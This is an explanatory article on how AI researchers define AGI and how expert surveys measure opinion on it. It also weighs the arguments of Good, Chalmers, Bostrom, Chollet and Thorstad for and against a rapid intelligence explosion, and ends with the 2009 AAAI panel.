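# What AI Researchers Think About AGI and Rapid Self-Improvement, and What the Evidence Shows

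## What AGI and an intelligence explosion mean, and how expert opinion on them is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether anyone can build it, how soon, and what would happen next. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so a machine that matched people at everything could take over building its own successors. Some researchers expect machine ability to rise very rapidly after that, while others expect progress to stay gradual. Since 2009, survey teams, interviewers and forecasting organisations have tried to find out how many researchers hold each view. Their results vary widely, partly because researchers disagree and partly because the teams used different definitions and questioned different people.

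### What the terms mean

AGI has no single threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people do. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a similar definition. A stricter definition that the report also lists requires a machine to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another definition, which divides human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%.

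Some survey teams avoid the term "AGI". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who expects machines to do most paid work soon, but doubts they will ever do all of it, could give an early date under OpenAI's definition and answer "never" under this one.

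Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all domains. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers describe it by how long it takes, which could be months or decades.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps design better AI, which then helps more with the next improvement. Weak forms of it already exist. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives three examples. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, got better at the games using a learning method that people had fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests each change on programming problems, and some of the changes make it better at finding later ones. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some that its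 developers use to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman, who doubts that AGI is near, argues that none of these comes close to sustaining and speeding up its own improvement without human help.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement fast enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Self-improvement alone does not guarantee one. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor that is better by the same amount, and the first redesign takes twelve months. If every later redesign takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24. In practice, limits on computing power and energy would end the series. If every redesign takes twelve months, progress is steady. If each one is harder and takes longer than the last, progress slows, even with machines doing all the work. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on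 Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave their interviewees a definition that fits only the accelerating case: AI builds more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, it could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted by the blog flyingpenguin in *Good 1964*). Good's argument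 implies that machines would keep improving but not how fast, since it does not establish that each redesign would be quicker than the last. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later set out the premises that a fuller version of the argument needs.

### Four questions that people often merge

A researcher who says "I don't believe in AGI" could be answering any of these:

- Is AGI possible in principle? This concerns any machine, built by any method, at any time.
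- When will it come? An answer needs a definition, and it also needs an event to put a date on. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could, they point out, both be right.
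- Will present methods produce it? Developers now train large neural networks, above all language models, on ever more data with ever more computing power, a strategy that researchers call scaling. Whether scaling is enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, according to Sarma and colleagues.
- Would rapid self-improvement follow? This one is conditional. A person can answer it while thinking that AGI is centuries away.

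François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, answers yes to some of these questions and no to others. He thinks people can build AGI, and the news site The Decoder has described his own approach to it. But when GPT-4.5 was a current model, he argued that the first ARC test had shown the limits of scaling. In his view, a system that only repeats learned skills lacks intelligence, which shows in finding solutions that nobody has already worked out. He rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, which his November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, attributes to a profound misunderstanding of what intelligence is. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system typically makes another part the bottleneck.

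These positions are consistent because the claim about bottlenecks concerns what a machine could do once it exists, and the claim about scaling concerns how to build it. A pollster who asked Chollet only whether AGI is achievable would group him with people who expect an explosion, while asking him only about scaling would group him with people who think AGI is impossible.

An expert's opinion of current methods also does not determine when they expect human-level AI. Brown University (2026) reported in April that the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun regards the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", while allowing that it could take much longer. A few years earlier, many people who believed in present methods would have predicted a longer wait.

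### How a survey turns opinions into numbers

A survey has a population, the people whose views it is meant to measure, and a sample, the people who answer. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, which they consider normal for a large survey of experts.

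If the 85% who did not reply hold different views from the 15% who did, the survey's average will be skewed, an error known as non-response bias. The size of the error is the share who did not reply multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. For example, if those who did not reply expected AGI ten years later on average, the survey's average would be eight and a half years too early. Survey teams cannot observe that difference directly, so they look for indirect signs of it. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who had answered with 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the base rate, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The team then checked whether respondents with such traits gave different answers, and mostly they did not. The clearest exception was that respondents who had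 taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

The team also tried to keep enthusiasts from dominating the responses. The invitations described the subject only vaguely and offered $50, and just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. This is decent evidence against a gross distortion, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one, in which people of the same age, country and employer decide whether to reply based on what they believe about the subject.

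Survey teams usually report the median, the answer that has half the respondents above it and half below, which can be far from the mean. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Neither number describes a consensus. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the average, but respondents could still disagree just as much.

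Questions about dates need more machinery, since few researchers would name a single year with confidence. A survey team can ask for the probability that something happens within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years, or for the number of years until it becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Grace and colleagues put one form to half their respondents and the other form to the rest. Through each person's three points they fitted a smooth curve, $F_i(t)$, which gives respondent $i$'s probability that the milestone has arrived by year $t$. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

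$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The result is an aggregate forecast, in which "a 50% chance by" a given year means that the averaged curve reaches 50% in that year. That year is not the same as the median of the years that individuals named for their own 50% point. If one respondent is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2100, the averaged curve stays at 50% for the seventy years in between. A wide aggregate forecast can therefore come from uncertain people or from confident people who disagree. Grace and colleagues also included respondents who wrote "never", treating them as expecting the event in 100 million years.

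All of this measures belief, and the researchers have no track record on AGI to judge them by. Some evidence has come in on narrower questions. The 2023 respondents gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. That is a reason to read the older dates as a record of what people thought at the time, though one early result does not refute a forecast that spread its probability over decades.

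### Interviews, panels and signed statements

Interviews can establish why researchers hold a view and what would change it. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. The 14% acceptance rate is almost the same as in the big survey, but the study recruited participants differently. Seven came from a literature search on self-improving AI, eight from conference workshops on related subjects, and ten from personal contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. People who work on a topic tend to take it seriously, so a count such as "20 of 25" cannot be used to estimate the share of all AI researchers who hold a view, and Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus.

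A forecasting panel asks the same people questions repeatedly, and many of the questions concern events near enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one for AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its first results in November 2025. Online platforms such as Metaculus do something similar with large crowds of volunteers, whom they score for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues note that scoring requires questions with precise, verifiable outcomes, so platforms have to replace "AGI" with something narrower. Narrower targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the crowd's forecast dates earlier. Skill at forecasting next year's events also doesn't necessarily carry over to an event without precedent.

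Signed statements are the weakest way to measure expert opinion, though they get the most attention. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Each signature shows that a named person publicly accepted that wording, but it gives no probability or date. There is also no list of people who read the statement and declined to sign, so nobody can calculate what share of the field agreed.

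### Which researchers count as the mainstream

Any claim about what "mainstream" AI researchers think depends on which group is surveyed. Grace and colleagues chose researchers who had published at the major conferences. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013. They included the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional society that admits only published researchers, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They also surveyed participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and in conferences on AGI, and they describe the AGI participants as committed to bringing AI research back to general intelligence. Anyone who belonged to more than one group received a single questionnaire, and the answer counted in each group.

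The third candidate is the staff of the companies that build the most capable systems, which Field and colleagues defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of them publish at the major conferences and so belong to both populations. But company researchers who published nothing in 2022 could not be invited to the 2023 survey, and those who were invited responded less often than academics.

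The choice of whom to ask matters because the groups disagree. In the interviews, company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants' explanations gave reasons both to trust the company researchers' view and to discount it. Company staff see unpublished progress first-hand, but people who already hold that view are also the most likely to join such companies, and the companies need to impress investors.

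## The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

I. J. Good's 1965 argument assumed, without support, that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at everything and that each redesign will come sooner than the last. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom tried to support these claims. Chalmers set the argument out in premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Bostrom examined how quickly AI would improve. Both arguments depend heavily on how much harder AI becomes to improve as it gets better, which is unknown.

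### Chalmers's premises and timetable

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises link the levels:

- Equivalence: people will build AI before long.
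- Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three are true, there will be superintelligence. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He says "within years" would not be an unreasonable reading of "soon after", and that some people would say days for the last step, but he argues only for decades in each case. He meant this to be conservative, since other writers had given much earlier dates. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades (before 2040), but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

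Someone could therefore accept all three premises without expecting years of AI progress to happen in months. A forty-year gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would fit Chalmers's conclusion.

Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, that the phrase just means "absent anything that may get in the way", and that Chalmers would not define his three levels. The published paper, however, defines the levels and limits what may count as a defeater. If AI+ systems were unable to design anything better, that would not count as a defeater, and the amplification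 premise would be false. Chalmers admits in a footnote that the distinction between lacking an ability and being prevented from using it is less clear when resources run short. A lack of energy might stop a capable machine from designing its successor, or it might mean that the machine never had the capacity.

### Why there would be human-level AI, and then something better

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and a system that behaves like a human counts as human-level AI.

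Philosophers had already attacked each of these steps, and Chalmers answers their objections in turn. Roger Penrose holds that no computer can emulate human thought, because the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then exploit the same processes, since his argument doesn't require an AI to be an ordinary computer. John Searle and Ned Block hold that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argues that a machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He leaves open one objection, a strong form of dualism on which something nonphysical steers the brain and engineers cannot reproduce it, though he sees little evidence for it.

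Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on his paper, and in one, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a weakness in this argument. Beings who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must already have evolved it, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion, so our existence is weak evidence of how likely that is. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers considered this and a related worry about complexity serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from emulation.

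Neither argument identifies which method will produce human-level AI. Chalmers listed machine learning as one possibility, and AI developers have since concentrated on it, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The emulation argument is still a reason to think human-level AI is possible, but evidence about when it will arrive now comes mostly from the progress of trained neural networks.

For the extension premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but does not qualify, because parents cannot improve the process to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation might not qualify either, since beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably does, because developers can improve the learning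 algorithm or train for longer. Someone who rejects the premise would have to argue that human intelligence is at the limit of what is possible, or of what people can create. That looks less plausible now than in 2010. Trained systems such as AlphaZero have since come to play Go better than any person, which is evidence that the human level is not the limit for such systems in at least one field.

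### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers states the amplification premise, which contains Good's idea, as a mathematical induction. He assumes that each generation of AI designs a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio. If the ratio is 10%, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the sequence reaches superintelligence in 49 generations, because 1.1 to the 49th power is about 107.

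The ratio does not shrink because Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers how it might fail, for example if a 10% gain led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. That sequence also goes on for ever, but it levels off about 21% above its starting point. Both sequences begin with the same 10% step, so someone who saw only that step could not tell which sequence was under way.

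Chalmers argues briefly for the thesis, saying that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers adds that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

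The induction does not establish how quickly each generation would follow the last. To support "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than brains. In his most extreme illustration, every two years of machine thinking produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first redesign takes two calendar years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many redesigns fit into four years. He immediately grants that physics forbids this. The designers of the 49th generation would have to think about 280 trillion times faster than the designers of the first. The speed-up would stop long before that, and hardware would then determine how long later generations took.

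Chalmers restates the argument for people who deny that "intelligence" names one measurable thing. His restatement uses two abilities. The first, such as programming, has to be self-amplifying, meaning that systems that are better at it can create systems that are better still. The second is an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it has to rise when the first does. In this version, an explosion in programming skill would matter only if other skills rose with it. Whether they would is an open question, though Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for science than for happiness.

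Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three classes. Structural obstacles would mean that no ability amplifies itself: intelligence might be near its upper limit, people might be unable to start the sequence, or returns might diminish, which he thinks is perhaps the most serious of the three. Correlation obstacles would confine the explosion to abilities of no wider interest. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, would prevent an explosion that was otherwise possible. These are either unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages, or missing or contrary motivation. If no explosion happens, he thinks the most likely reason is that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to cause one.

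### What the 2012 commentators disputed

Chalmers counted about four of the 26 commentaries as endorsing the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, about eleven more as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as outright sceptical. Eight of the commentators were AI researchers. He listed six of them as endorsing the claim or sympathetic to it, and two, Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott, as outright sceptics. All the commentators were willing to write an article about the singularity, so their views can't be taken as representative of the field.

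McDermott's objection came closest to addressing the proportionality thesis. He wrote that a series of improvements can continue without end and still approach a limit if each is much smaller than the one before. This fails as a logical objection because Chalmers had defined the series so that every step is at least as large as a fixed minimum. But McDermott raises the right question about real systems, since nobody knows whether their improvements would stay that large. McDermott also argued that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small extension to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods, which is the proportionality thesis reworded.

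Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that AI could never lead to superintelligence, because ordinary computers cannot create machines of a mathematically more powerful class. Chalmers answered that if human brains belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then so do the brains of mice, apes and Einstein, and that nothing suggests people are near the top of that class. Aleksander thought that designing a system more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning might reach human-level AI by a route quite unlike human thought. Developers have since built today's language models without a complete theory of the human mind, which favours Chalmers's view.

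The economist Robin Hanson complained, more unusually, that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that superintelligence would arrive eventually anyway, because average scores on intelligence tests have risen by three points per decade and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that 300 years of such gains would add 90 points, which would produce very clever people but nothing as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

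Chalmers also argued that something close to an explosion could happen even if machines could not become much cleverer than people. In his example, a system that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond us through speed and numbers alone. This argument is a useful fallback because it doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, but it assumes that the work consists of thinking, and the Manhattan Project also had to build reactors and enrich uranium.

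A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences challenged the argument with a parallel. Training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher", someone better than every existing teacher, could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but almost nobody would believe the conclusion. It lacks a reason to think that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better, generation after generation. Chalmers suggested that the fixed capacity of the human brain may stop the improvement, and that AI design may have no such limit. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

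### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took human-level AI as given and asked how long the takeoff from there to superintelligence would last. His takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to present-day information and tools. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. That is a much stronger claim than Chalmers's, whose timetable would allow what Bostrom calls a slow takeoff.

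Bostrom's reasoning uses one equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence and $dI/dt$ is the rate at which it rises. $O$ is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true by definition, because $R$ is defined as $O$ divided by $dI/dt$. Any prediction therefore has to come from assumptions about how $O$ and $R$ behave.

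At the start, people supply nearly all the optimization power. As the system improves, it does more of the design work, until at a point that Bostrom calls the crossover it contributes more than everyone else together. For simplicity, suppose that it then does all the work and that its design effort equals its intelligence, so that $O = I$. If recalcitrance is a constant $k$, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}, \qquad I(t) = I_0\,e^{t/k}$$

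where $I_0$ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. It need not be fast. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even a doubling every two years would take twenty.

Now suppose instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that $R = 1/I$. A system twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort and finds each unit of improvement half as hard:

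$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^2, \qquad I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - I_0 t}$$

Intelligence becomes infinite when $t$ reaches $1/I_0$, because the denominator is then zero. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Bostrom's version keeps a constant amount of outside help, $c$, which gives $dI/dt = (c + I)I$. He sets $c$ so that the system doubles every 18 months before it begins contributing to its own improvement. After the crossover, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. He notes that growth would reach physical limits first.

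The two cases differ only in how recalcitrance behaves. If we keep $O = I$ but make other assumptions about recalcitrance, we get the following results.

| How recalcitrance changes as $I$ rises | Growth rate $dI/dt$ is proportional to | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ | $I^2$ | half as long as the last |
| Stays constant | $I$ | the same time as the last |
| Rises as $\sqrt{I}$ | $\sqrt{I}$ | about 1.4 times as long |
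| Rises as $I$ | a constant | twice as long |

The machine does all of its own design work in every row, but the outcomes range from an explosion to slow, steady progress. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the problem gets harder.

Even the explosive row may overstate how fast AI could improve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The equation $dI/dt = I^2$ requires the time between doublings to shrink towards zero. That can't happen unless the generation time, which is the time it takes one AI to produce a better one, also shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. A system whose capability was squared with every one-month generation would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four months, but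 it would never reach infinity. The difference might matter little to people living through those months, but if each generation needed a training run or an experiment that takes weeks, a takeoff in hours would be impossible.

### Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance

Bostrom gave several reasons for thinking that improvement would be easy around the human level. A single missing insight might be holding AI back, and finding it could take a system from below human level to far above it. A machine with a ten-year-old's understanding and a computer's reading speed could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. The first human-level system might also run on modest hardware, so its owners could multiply its computing power by buying more.

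*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, reconstructs the argument in ten steps. Its writer found the argument weak because unread text and unused hardware would each give a single boost, and the developers of a nearly human-level system would probably have used up both already. A comment under the post asked why anyone would have an AI that could read extremely fast but had not yet read most of the internet. Developers have since trained language models on enormous quantities of text while the models were still well short of human ability, so the boost from unread text has mostly been used up. The hardware part of the argument has held up better in one respect. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that trained a human-level system could immediately run a great many copies.

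The post describes the step about the crossover as the most controversial. Bostrom's argument requires either explosive growth before the crossover or a crossover soon after the human level, and more interest and investment would not guarantee either. In the post's example, if Google's engineers made its search engine 10% faster, its staff would benefit because they use it too. But if searching takes up 0.5% of their working time, they save only 0.05%, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback is strong only if a product does most of the work of improving it. Programming and running experiments make up a much larger share of AI research than searching does of Google's work, so AI is a better candidate for strong feedback than a search engine, but how much better has to be measured.

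### Chollet's objection from the environment

François Chollet's essay of November 2017 rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity inside a machine that engineers can turn up. In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also says that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation.

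The claim about general intelligence is the weakest part. It draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result implying that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a response on a discussion forum, points out that most of those problems come from universes of pure randomness, and a superintelligent machine would have to outperform people only in this one. Chalmers's version with two abilities also avoids the claim, since it never mentions general intelligence.

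Chollet's point about civilisation is more interesting. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts. Human techne has grown enormously while human brains have stayed much the same. If progress mostly comes from techne, a cleverer machine would not by itself bring much progress. But a machine trained on human writing starts with much of civilisation's techne. When commentators in 2012 worried that AI would lack embodiment and culture, Chalmers answered that developers could supply both by putting AI systems in robot bodies or among other intelligent systems.

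Chollet's remaining argument, about bottlenecks, is a serious one. In a later interview clip titled *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he gives science as an example of a system that improves itself without exploding. He accepts there that people can speed up any problem-solving process. So he disagrees with Bostrom about how long an acceleration lasts before something else holds it back, and that depends more on facts about AI research than on the nature of intelligence.

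In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Thorstad suggests this measure as one way to make the idea of growing machine intelligence precise, which could help the people Chollet criticised.

### Thorstad's objection from growth rates

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that they would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad acknowledges that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse this hypothesis, but he thinks it should be uncontroversial that it is false. He was still defending this position in an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

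He begins by arguing that anyone who predicts rapid growth through many orders of magnitude needs unusually strong evidence, because rapid growth is common but rarely continues that far. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad then gives reasons to expect machine intelligence to level off as well. One is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so machines would face it too. Physical limits are another reason. The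 transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and each new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to a takeoff in days, but a weaker one to a moderate takeoff. AI research at ten times its present pace would make five years of progress in six months, which most people would call an intelligence explosion.

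Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example, Turing, is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were all still available. It doesn't show whether the proportionality thesis would hold through dozens of rounds of improvement. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it's false.

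Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more technical. Bostrom got $R = 1/I$ by assuming that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort. He thought this roughly matched Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. But Thorstad cites economists who found that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

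The figure doesn't support that conclusion on its own. Hardware that doubles every two years for 43 years grows about three-million-fold, and so does the number of transistors gained each year. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is effort divided by the rate of gain. Effort rose eighteen-fold while the rate of gain rose three-million-fold, so recalcitrance fell by a factor of more than 150,000. It fell a little more slowly than $1/I$, but still fast enough for growth to go to infinity if machines did design work in proportion to their transistor count.

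Thorstad's objection therefore depends on another of his claims, that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. If every doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, progress was steady while effort rose eighteenfold, and recalcitrance did increase. Chess and Go ratings complicate the comparison because they are logarithmic by design, so each equal rise in rating multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that an argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

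We can avoid deciding which scale deserves to be called intelligence by asking how much more AI research a better AI gets done. Economists study this as the returns to research effort and can estimate it from data. Thorstad has shown that Bostrom assumed a favourable answer without good evidence, so high confidence in a fast takeoff is unreasonable. Thorstad's own confidence that the hypothesis is false also seems too high, given the same lack of evidence.

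### What researchers are in a position to judge

Some of these disputes are conceptual, and no survey of AI researchers could resolve them. One example is whether an emulated brain would have a mind, which doesn't affect the argument if intelligence is defined by behaviour.

The equivalence premise is mostly empirical. Researchers know something about what AI systems can do and where they still fail, and Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed researchers on when human-level machines would arrive. The extension premise is even closer to researchers' daily work, because it depends on whether current methods keep producing better systems when developers add computing power or improve the algorithms.

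The proportionality thesis is also empirical, but the relevant evidence will take longer to get. Researchers can report how much AI speeds up their own work and whether improvements are getting harder to find, but nobody has observed a machine more intelligent than every human design its successor. An opinion about the fortieth generation is an extrapolation from the first, and a first gain of 10% doesn't show whether the next will be 10% or 5%.

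AI researchers have little special expertise on defeaters, because the ones Chalmers thought most likely depend on what governments, companies and the machines themselves decide to do. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, their consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. A survey respondent who expected governments to intervene could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still answer that an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

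## The AAAI panel of 2009 and the surveys of 2009 to 2016

In 2008, two years before Chalmers published his premises, the AAAI, a leading society of AI researchers, asked some of its best-known members to consider whether an intelligence explosion was realistic. As a group, they were sceptical. Over the next eight years, four surveys collected predictions of when human-level AI or superintelligence would arrive. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni started a public argument by presenting the results of his survey as a refutation of Nick Bostrom's, although the dates predicted in the two surveys hardly conflict.

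### The panel on long-term AI futures

The society was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs, Etzioni, and the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. Their instructions, which named I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, were to separate myths from realistic concerns about the long-term future.

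The members divided into three groups. One, chaired by David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago, dealt with the pace of progress and the control of machines. The other two dealt with shorter-term problems and with legal and ethical questions. The members exchanged views by email and phone for several months. Then 19 of the 25 met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had held a famous meeting about recombinant DNA in 1975. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) said the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

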